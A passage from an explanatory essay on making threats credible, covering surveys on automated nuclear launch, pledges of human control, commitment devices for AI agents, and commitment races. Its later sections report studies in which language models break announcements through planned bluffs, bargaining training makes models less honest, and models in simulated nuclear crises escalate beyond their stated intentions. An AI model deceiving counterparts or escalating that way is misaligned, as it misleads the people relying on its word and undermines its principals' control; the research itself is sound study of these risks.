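| Explicit threats each participant read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No (39.1%, against 38.5%) |
| Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | Yes | Not clearly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make a mistaken launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | Not clearly (28.2%, against 26.3%) |

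In the first study, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the non-automated threat. Between 42% and 47% of participants still supported crossing it. Automation did not make people see Russia as more dangerous or want more military spending, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already alarmed them.

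*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reports how people reacted to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first study, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line was 54% after the vague warning and 45% after the explicit threat. Making the threat explicit therefore changed willingness to fight more than automating it did.

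The studies give conflicting evidence on the theory that people back down from automated threats because they find them more believable. In the second public study, people found the automated threat more believable but were not clearly more willing to back down. The members of Parliament were more willing to back down but did not find the threat more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for the members' answers. The members may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, and so more inclined to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought it easier to tell voters that they had given way to an unprecedented machine. The second explanation fits the finding by Levy and colleagues that voters forgive a leader who cites new information, but the surveys did not test either explanation. The effect is small in absolute terms, since nine percent of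 117 members is about ten people.

The members' average estimate of 39% is more informative than the lack of a difference. They had read that the system was on and would launch automatically, so anyone who fully accepted this should have put the chance of a launch close to 100%, allowing for malfunction. Many must have doubted the system or expected someone to stop it.

### What a survey cannot show about a crisis

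The researchers told participants that the machine was on. A cabinet would have to infer this from intelligence reports that might conflict. The participants also answered alone, within minutes and with nothing at stake. Ministers would consult allies, talk to Moscow and look for ways to help Estonia without setting off the launch. For example, a machine set to respond to missiles and strike aircraft might not respond to ground troops or sabotage.

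Russia had also made nuclear threats over Ukraine without carrying them out, which might have made participants skeptical. But it had accepted enormous losses in that war, which might have made its threats more believable. The results may not hold for a threatener with a different record.

The experiments also covered only the target, so they can't show whether a leader would give up control over nuclear weapons. In the policy magazine article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz say most leaders are unlikely to do so.

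### When the machine is wrong

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly concluded that the warning was false and reported a malfunction. If the warning had gone straight to an automatic launcher, nobody could have corrected the mistake.

The danger depends heavily on what triggers the system. Dead Hand was designed to detect explosions on Soviet soil, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The system in the Estonia story would respond to early-warning data, the kind that gave a false alarm in 1983.

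A small chance of error can cancel the benefit of a nuclear threat. Suppose the island is worth 0.8 to an unresolved threatener, a nuclear war would be a loss of 100, and the threatener's machine makes every target give way. If the chance of a false launch is above about 0.8%, the threatener does better without the machine. With a 0.1% chance of a false launch each month, the cumulative chance would reach that level in about eight months.

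Errors could come from several sources.

- **Poor data.** There are no records of nuclear wars from which to train a machine-learning system, so developers would have to use simulations. A Soviet program for estimating the risk of an American first strike, called VRYAN, went wrong without any technical fault. Its operators gave it mostly data that confirmed their fears, which contributed to a Soviet alert during a NATO exercise in 1983.
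- **Speed.** In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe out about a trillion dollars of stock market value within minutes. The market recovered, but a city would not.
- **Hacking.** An outsider could trigger a launch or prevent one. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could do so chose a nuclear attack. A vulnerable system may therefore invite the strike that its owner wants to deter.

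Keeping a person in the chain helps only if that person is willing to doubt the machine. People tend to trust a computer's output too readily, which researchers call automation bias, and a future officer in Petrov's position might trust a sophisticated system more than he trusted his. An override would let the leader stop a mistaken launch, but it would also let her back down from a real challenge, which would make the threat less credible.

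Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might help the threatener by making the target give way. This works only if giving way gets the machine switched off. But they asked about mistaken launches that happen even when NATO has respected the line. If that risk is high, the target gains less safety by respecting the line and has less reason to do so.

### Could automatic retaliation prevent war?

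Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States may need an automated system for responding to nuclear attack. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to react, so an attacker might hope to destroy a country's communications and kill its leaders before they could order a response. An attacker would gain nothing from such a strike if retaliation were certain.

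The argument is strongest for a system that waits for nuclear explosions, as Dead Hand did. Such a system makes it safer for leaders to wait, and it threatens only retaliation that they would probably order anyway. But a government can get much the same assurance from weapons that would survive a first strike. Horowitz argues that the more confident countries are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to take dangerous risks with AI. Better-protected weapons and communications would remove the temptation to automate without the danger of a false launch. On this reasoning, countries with vulnerable forces are the most likely to automate, and they also have the least time to check a warning.

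The technology can also serve aggression, as in the Estonia story, where Russia uses its machine to protect a conquest. Even scholars who see benefits in AI for early warning mostly want people to decide whether to launch. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, for example, think AI could strengthen nuclear stability but say a person should always be involved in choosing targets and using the weapons.

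### Believing that the machine is on

The target has to believe four separate things about an automated threat, and the last is the hardest to prove.

| What the target must believe | Possible evidence | Why it might still doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The machine exists and works | A public test | A government can stage a test |
| It is switched on | Spies, intercepted messages, the leader's public statement | The owner could switch it off without telling anyone |
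| It will launch on the announced condition | Its source code | No state is likely to share the code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it |
| Nobody can override it | Almost none | The owner has good reason to keep a secret override |

Software agents that bargain with one another may be able to inspect each other's code, but nuclear-armed states have strong reasons not to allow it. Schwartz and Horowitz think a target would also consider the threatener's situation. A claim to have automated a threat might be more believable from a leader who is losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust his own officers. A public claim also puts the leader's reputation at risk, because a target that catches her lying will doubt her next claim.

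They add that the target need not be certain the machine is real and running, and the island game supports this when war is nuclear. Suppose the island is worth at most 1.5 to the target, the target would lose 100 in a war, and the threatener would back down if the machine were fake. The target should then stay away if it thinks there is more than about a 1.5% chance that the machine is real and running.

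But this gives the threatener a reason to announce a machine and never build it, since the announcement alone could deter the target without risking a false launch. A target that understands this should be suspicious of any such claim. Real people also don't seem to decide the way the game's target does. In the first Estonia study, most participants thought Russia would probably carry out an explicit nuclear threat, and nearly half still supported crossing the line. They may have valued Estonia and NATO's promise far more than the game's target values the island.

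### Pledges of human control

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in a joint paper in 2022, and China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear arms. Russia has made no such pledge.

These statements are not treaties. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have fairly easily disavowed launch by algorithm but have not formally committed to renouncing it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The UN recorded 118 votes in favor, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted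 against. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. The American, British and French votes do not necessarily contradict those countries' pledges, which cover only the main decisions, while the resolution covers whole command and communications systems.

In November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that a person makes the decision, or only that a person could have stopped it. The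 Arms Control Association argues that cooperative agreements still have to turn the principle of human control into working safeguards (*AI and Nuclear Command*, 2026). At a UN conference on December 4, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states, all of which had boycotted the conference, to ensure human control (Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

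Schwartz and Horowitz propose that the nuclear powers make a binding agreement not to automate launches, and that each also write the ban into its own law. They concede that other countries might be unable to verify compliance, since a government can't easily prove that it has no such machine. They hope a government would suffer more for breaking a formal promise, so making one is itself a way of tying hands. The promise should work better against a government that wants to coerce others with an automatic launcher, which has to tell them about the machine and so break its promise in public, than against one that wants only to guarantee retaliation, as the Soviet Union did, and could keep the machine secret.

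## Commitment devices for AI agents

Many AI systems already act for people, companies and states with little supervision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes groups of AI agents trading assets worth millions of dollars and recommending actions to commanders in battle. An agent that bargains will sometimes make a threat, and the target will need a reason to believe it. Whether the threat is credible also depends on the agent's principal (the person, company or state it acts for), who can usually step in.

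Suppose a shipping company lets an AI agent run a profitable route, and the agent warns a rival that the company will start a price war if the rival opens a competing service. Using the numbers from the island game, in millions of dollars, the route is worth $3 million to a resolved company and $800,000 to an unresolved one. Only a resolved company would willingly fight the price war. The agent can sink costs or tie its hands in several ways.

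| Device | What the threatener pledges | Who checks it | Who can undo it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk:** payment destroyed in public | Money that is already gone | Anyone who sees the payment | No one | The sum is trivial to a rich principal |
| **Sunk:** non-refundable deposit | A fee, for example to reserve extra ships | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier secretly returns the fee |
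| **Tied:** bond | Money lost on retreat | Whoever holds the money | The holder | The sum is too small, or the holder lets the company off |
| **Tied:** smart contract | Money, or the threatened act itself | A program, using data that someone supplies | No one, unless its authors kept a way in | False data or a coding error sets it off |
| **Tied:** readable code | The agent's future decisions | The target | The principal, by running other code | The target reads one program and faces another |
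| **Tied:** lasting identity | The agent's record | Future partners | The principal, by starting under a new name | A new name costs little |
| **Tied:** principal's public instruction | The principal's own reputation | Anyone who hears it | The principal | No one minds when the principal changes its mind |

The deposit on extra ships is partly a reducible cost, because it makes a price war cheaper to fight.

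### How large a bond has to be

A bond replaces the loss that voters would impose on a leader with a fixed sum of money. The company leaves the money with an outside party and loses it if the rival enters and the agent doesn't cut prices. By the earlier calculations, 40% of unresolved companies would bluff with a bond of $200,000, posting it and then backing down if the rival entered. A bond of about $530,000 makes bluffing unprofitable, so only resolved companies post one. At $1.02 million or more, an unresolved company that has posted the bond would rather fight than lose it.

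These thresholds depend on the market as well as the company. The $530,000 figure assumes that 40% of rivals would stay out if they were sure of a price war. If two-thirds would stay out, bluffing works more often, and about 27% of unresolved companies would post $530,000 as a bluff. It would take a $1.6 million bond to make bluffing unprofitable, but lock-in begins at $1.02 million. No bond in such a market separates resolved companies from unresolved ones, because a bond below $1.02 million permits bluffs and a larger one commits both types to the price war.

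It also matters who receives the money that a retreating company loses. If the rival receives it, the rival has more reason to test the threat. With a bond of $200,000, the share of unresolved companies that bluff then falls from 40% to about 29%, but the risk of a price war stays the same. If a third party receives it, the rival can pay that party to cancel the arrangement, as Schelling's house seller could. Destroying the money avoids both problems.

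Unlike a vow, a bond requires cash, and the agent can stake only what its principal gives it, which caps the penalty. Locking up $530,000 for a year also costs about $26,500 in lost interest at 5%, whether or not a rival appears, so every bond sinks a small cost as well as tying the agent's hands.

### Letting a program hold the money

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can alter. It can hold an agent's bond and destroy it, without anyone's approval, if the agent breaks its commitment. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) applies the idea to two cars at an intersection. A driver has no reason to ignore the signal if doing so would destroy a bond worth more than she would gain.

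The program still has to find out what happened. It can read payments on its own ledger but not the fares in a shipping office, so somebody must report them, and that person can lie or take a bribe. The wording of the threat therefore matters. A promise to cut published fares by 30% within a week of the rival's first sailing is easy to check, unlike a promise to "compete hard". Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments where anyone watching the game can detect a breach. One of their examples is disarmament, a promise never to use a particular move.

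Agents could write such terms themselves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests language models that bargain over contracts in forms ranging from ordinary prose to executable code. Agents can make excuses to get out of a contract written in prose, as leaders do with vague warnings, but a contract written in code is carried out even when the excuse is good. If the rival's ship entered the port only to escape a storm, a badly written contract would start the price war anyway.

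### Code that the other side can read

Letting others read a program's source code can also make its commitments credible. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. He called a stable pair of programs a program equilibrium. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives an earlier example by R. Preston McAfee for the prisoner's dilemma. The program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. When both players submit it, both programs cooperate. If one player changes the program in order to cheat, the codes no longer match, so the other program defects too and the player gains nothing by cheating.

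The same openness could support a threat. If the rival can read that the agent will cut fares whenever a competing service opens, it doesn't need to estimate the company's resolve. But readable code also shows when the agent will back down. If the program stops the price war once losses reach $500,000, the rival knows it only has to hold out until then. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a player whose program always makes the same choice loses every time to an opponent who can read it.

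Today's agents are also hard to inspect, because a language model's behavior comes from billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of instructions. Even with simpler programs, Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall*, the commitment fails if the owner hides part of the code or changes it after the inspection. They discuss a partial remedy, the trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that protects a program even from the machine's owner. The chip can issue cryptographic proof of which program is running inside. However, researchers have broken into such areas by measuring memory use and timing. The proof also doesn't show what the program will do or whether a second agent is running somewhere else.

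Hammond and colleagues note that having agents read each other's code has not yet found practical applications. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also describes revealing source code as potentially impractical.

### An agent has no voters

A prime minister who breaks a vow loses votes, so the penalty falls on the person who decides whether to break it. When an AI agent backs down, its principal loses the money staked on the commitment. That penalty ties the agent's hands only if the agent gives weight to its principal's losses, or if the principal makes the final decision.

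The principal can also escape some penalties in ways that a leader can't. Suppose a broken threat would cost the agent $20,000 on each of its next 30 deals, because partners would trust it less. Its record is worth $600,000, more than the $530,000 needed to stop bluffing. But the company could shut the agent down and start a copy under a new name. It would then lose only what a newcomer gives up before others trust it. Hammond and colleagues suggest unique identifiers for agents, which would make records harder to shed. An identifier that names the principal would work better, because replacing a company costs more than replacing its software.

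A principal can overrule its agent, or retrain it before the threat is tested, so a rival may ignore the agent and appeal to the company's managers. Schelling's trade negotiators were strong because Congress would not reconvene in time to change their instructions. An agent is in a similar position only if its principal can't or won't step in. But never stepping in is dangerous, because the agent's mistakes go uncorrected. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted it.

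An agent may be easier to examine than a politician, because a rival with a copy of the agent could run it through the same dispute a thousand times and count how often it gives way. A company that intends to stand firm has reason to allow this, so refusing would look suspicious. The test works only if the copy can't tell it from a real dispute and the company doesn't change the agent afterward.

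### The same devices help extortionists

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because a device that makes promises believable can make threats believable too. They expect people to build agents with this ability because it is useful for cooperation. For example, an AI system could commit to erasing a trade secret after evaluating it, which no human consultant can reliably do.

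Hammond and colleagues use ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, as an example of how commitment devices can do harm. If a victim has only a 50% chance of recovering files worth $1 million after paying, the victim should pay at most $500,000. If a smart contract released the decryption key automatically on payment, the victim might pay nearly the full $1 million. The threat was already credible in this case, and the extortionist profits from making the promise to return the files more credible. They also worry that AI-controlled weapons would make it easier to back complicated demands with force.

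It may be possible to enforce commitments in a way that favors cooperation over extortion. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* explains that in the prisoner's dilemma, no one-sided commitment leads both players to cooperate. Each has to commit on the condition that the other does, whereas a threat needs only one party's commitment. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for cooperation among language models, uses mutual contracts, in which each agent proposes terms and the group votes on them. A court or platform that enforced only agreements signed by every party would help cooperators more than extortionists, although a victim can sign under pressure.

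Hammond and colleagues think records of past conduct may also favor cooperation. An agent can earn a reputation for carrying out threats only if it follows through even when doing so harms its own interests, and then escapes punishment.

### The race to commit first

Commitment devices benefit whoever uses them first. Suppose AI agents now negotiate for the two leaders who were dividing river water worth 100 points. Each agent can bind itself to refuse any share below 60. If only one does so, it gets 65 and the other gets 35. If neither does, each gets 50. If both do, the talks fail and each gets 30.

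Suppose each agent must choose whether to bind itself without seeing the other's choice. It does better by binding itself unless it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. If both reason this way, each binds itself three times out of four, and the talks fail 56% of the time. Each agent averages about 39 points, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

As with the two leaders, an agent that sees its rival's commitment first does best to accept 35. Each agent therefore gains by committing early, before it has learned much about the other side. Its demands are most likely to be mistaken at that point. Hammond and colleagues call this a commitment race and warn that in a large network, a few agents' commitments could set off many others. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, gives the example of a powerful AI that hands its demands to a subordinate agent bound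 to instructions that others can audit. If its rival did the same, their demands might be incompatible and neither could withdraw them.

Governments face the same temptation, but software can act in a fraction of a second and might predict its rival by simulating it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that a superintelligent AI could protect itself by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the method could keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. A compulsory delay might also help, since each agent could see the other's demand before either became final, but the agents would then compete to be the last to withdraw.

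### Whether language models keep their word

Keeping a promise and carrying out a threat both require an agent to do what it said it would, even when that is no longer in its interest. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether language models do this without a commitment device.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six kinds of one-round game. In one, players share a lake that collapses if they catch too many fish. The researchers assigned each player a public announcement, then asked the model for its private choice. On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Usually, their written reasoning showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise.

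This result is a baseline rather than evidence of unusual dishonesty. The researchers had written the announcements, and breaking them carried no penalty, so a model that ignored them behaved as game theory predicts for cheap talk.

In a second experiment, the models made their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three leading models play six games for ten rounds, recording each model's private plan, public announcement and final action. Most broken announcements were planned bluffs rather than changes of mind, including more than 90% of those in the most deceptive conditions. The same model could be honest throughout one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so a good record in one kind of dispute may be weak evidence of honesty in a different kind.

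Some models also treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk. This produced differences in payoffs in the first round that lasted through all ten. An agent could therefore make a sincere threat, have it ignored by a rival's agent that ignores all announcements, and end up in a price war that neither principal wanted.

Training can make an AI agent's threats less credible. *Used Car Salesbots* (2026) reports that models trained to maximize their own gains in bargaining became better bargainers and less honest, whether they were trained as buyers or sellers. Companies will presumably want agents that bargain hard, and those agents' unsupported threats deserve the least belief.

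### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who works on strategy at King's College London, studied threats more directly. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, a model announced an intended action and then chose a real one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Newer models have since replaced all three.

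Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. Opponents rated Claude and GPT-5.2 highly credible in about half of their assessments and Gemini in 21%.

| Claude's action | Matched the announcement | Milder than announced | More aggressive than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to nuclear posturing | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Nuclear demonstrations and first limited use | 27% | 3% | 70% |
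| Wider nuclear strikes and threats of all-out war | 40% | 0% | 60% |

When Claude acted at the nuclear level, it mostly did more than it had said it would, whereas the usual worry about a threat is that the threatener will do less. But the table groups turns by what Claude did, so a nuclear threat it abandoned would appear in the first row. The table may therefore understate how often Claude bluffed at the nuclear level.

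The threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and 18% of the time after actual nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. In one game against itself, Claude ordered a nuclear campaign after reasoning that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve." It behaved as though it faced an audience cost, although no outside audience could punish it.

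A record of restraint could also mislead opponents. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline and lost all of them, because opponents learned that they could push it. When it faced defeat on a fixed turn, it won 75% of its games, some by sudden nuclear escalation. Before one such attack, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it said it would.

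Payne also describes a "credibility trap", in which threats speed up a conflict when both sides believe them. When Claude played itself, each side found the other credible, and the game reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. GPT-5.2 was just as credible when it played itself, but that game lasted 40 turns without any nuclear use. Two games can't show that credibility caused the escalation.

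The simulation offered little reward for compromise, since every game ended with a winner. It also replaced some choices at random with more aggressive ones, to represent accidents. So the results are better evidence that models bluff, track reputations and misread each other than that they would start a real nuclear war. None of these experiments tested whether the risk of forfeiting a bond would make models keep their word more often or make opponents believe them.

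### When the prize is decisive

States competing over AI also face a commitment problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a future in which the United States seems about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning lasting dominance over every rival. A rival that feared for its survival might attack first. To prevent this, the United States would have to promise not to use its advantage to destroy other states' independence. Tying hands works the same way for this promise as for a threat. The promise is credible if the United States would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

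An ordinary audience cost is probably too small to make a government keep its promise. Suppose that dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and that breaking its promise would cost it 20. It would break the promise and gain a net 80. Patell and Guest doubt that the cost would even stay at 20.

- American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it.
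- Other governments punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state would need them less.
- If AI made the country vastly richer, a penalty that looks large now would look small by then.

The power shift problem arises when a state becomes too powerful for its earlier commitments to bind it. There is also a type shift problem. Even if a rival trusts the state's current president, it can't know who will hold office when the state gains its advantage, or how such power would change that person.

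Sinking costs doesn't make reassurance credible either. In the island game, a resolved threatener gained more from deterrence than an unresolved one, so it was willing to spend more. With reassurance, an aggressive government gains more than a restrained one. Suppose the United States would lose 30 in a preventive war. A restrained government gains 30 by avoiding the war, while an aggressive one gains 130 because it also gets to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore spend any sum on reassurance that a restrained one would.

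Patell and Guest therefore look for larger and more material penalties. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But losing the chips might matter too little compared with gaining dominance, and an aggressive United States might try to take them back by force. Another idea is a switch that automatically cuts the power to crucial military data centers if sensors detect an American first strike. An adversary could try to trigger the switch with false evidence of a strike, and new AI systems might not have one. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today.

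The prospects are better when the rival is uncertain. Suppose the rival would lose 100 by falling under American domination and 30 by fighting a preventive war. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30%. Suppose it puts a 70% chance on each of three steps: that an advantage large enough for domination is possible, that the United States would get it first, and that the United States would then abuse it. The combined chance is 34%, so the rival attacks. If the last estimate falls to 60%, the combined chance is 29%, and the rival waits. A penalty far too small to restrain a government set on domination could still prevent this war if it made the rival slightly less suspicious.
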